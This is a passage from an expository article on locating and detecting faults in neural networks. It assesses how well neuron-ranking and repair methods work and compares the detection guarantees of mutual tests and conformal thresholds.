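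The measure was the share of altered neurons that appeared on the method's list of suspects, averaged over lists of increasing length, up to a fifth of the network. The best version of Tactical averaged about 0.21 over the 12 combinations of network and requirement, roughly double the 0.10 for random choice, and ranged from 0.10 to 0.30. These figures are averages over all the scoring formulas, so they may understate what Tarantula alone achieves. Even so, the lists missed most of the altered neurons.

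The repair results look much better, but they do not show that the method had found the right neurons. Lyu and colleagues let a search program change the weights of the suspected neurons in 12 altered networks and six that had trained badly. The networks had passed between 12% and 89% of their tests before the repair, and all 18 passed every test afterward. The search aimed to raise the pass rate on a given set of tests, and the paper describes no separate set for checking the result. The search may also have compensated for the faults by changing healthy neurons, and the paper makes no comparison with repairing randomly chosen ones.

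### Weighing assumptions against promises

The methods rank as follows, with the strongest promise first:

| Method | What it assumes | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual tests | At most $t$ units fail at once, and healthy units always test correctly | Identifies every failed unit |
| Bound on average mistakes | Independent labelled cases, typical of future use | Limits false alarms and missed failures together, on average |
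| Conformal threshold | New healthy runs resemble the calibration runs | Limits false alarms |
| Neural residual with a normal-distribution threshold | Residuals are normal, and the network estimates their spread correctly | Limits false alarms |
| Neuron scores | Failed and passed tests, and access to the network's neurons | A list of suspects, with no guarantee |

The strongest guarantee assumes that three networks will never make the same mistake, which is the hardest assumption to justify. No amount of healthy data can show that it holds, whereas an engineer can calibrate a threshold by recording more healthy runs. For a single learned component, the conformal threshold is usually the best starting point because it needs no examples of faults.

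Combining the two methods takes more data than either table row suggests. Five units that measure the same quantity give ten pairwise comparisons. If each comparison has a conformal threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a healthy run can be as high as 50%. Keeping this chance to 5% requires a rate of 0.5% for each comparison, and so at least 199 calibration runs. The lower rate also raises the thresholds, so the mutual tests can identify a failed unit only if its error is large enough to exceed them.
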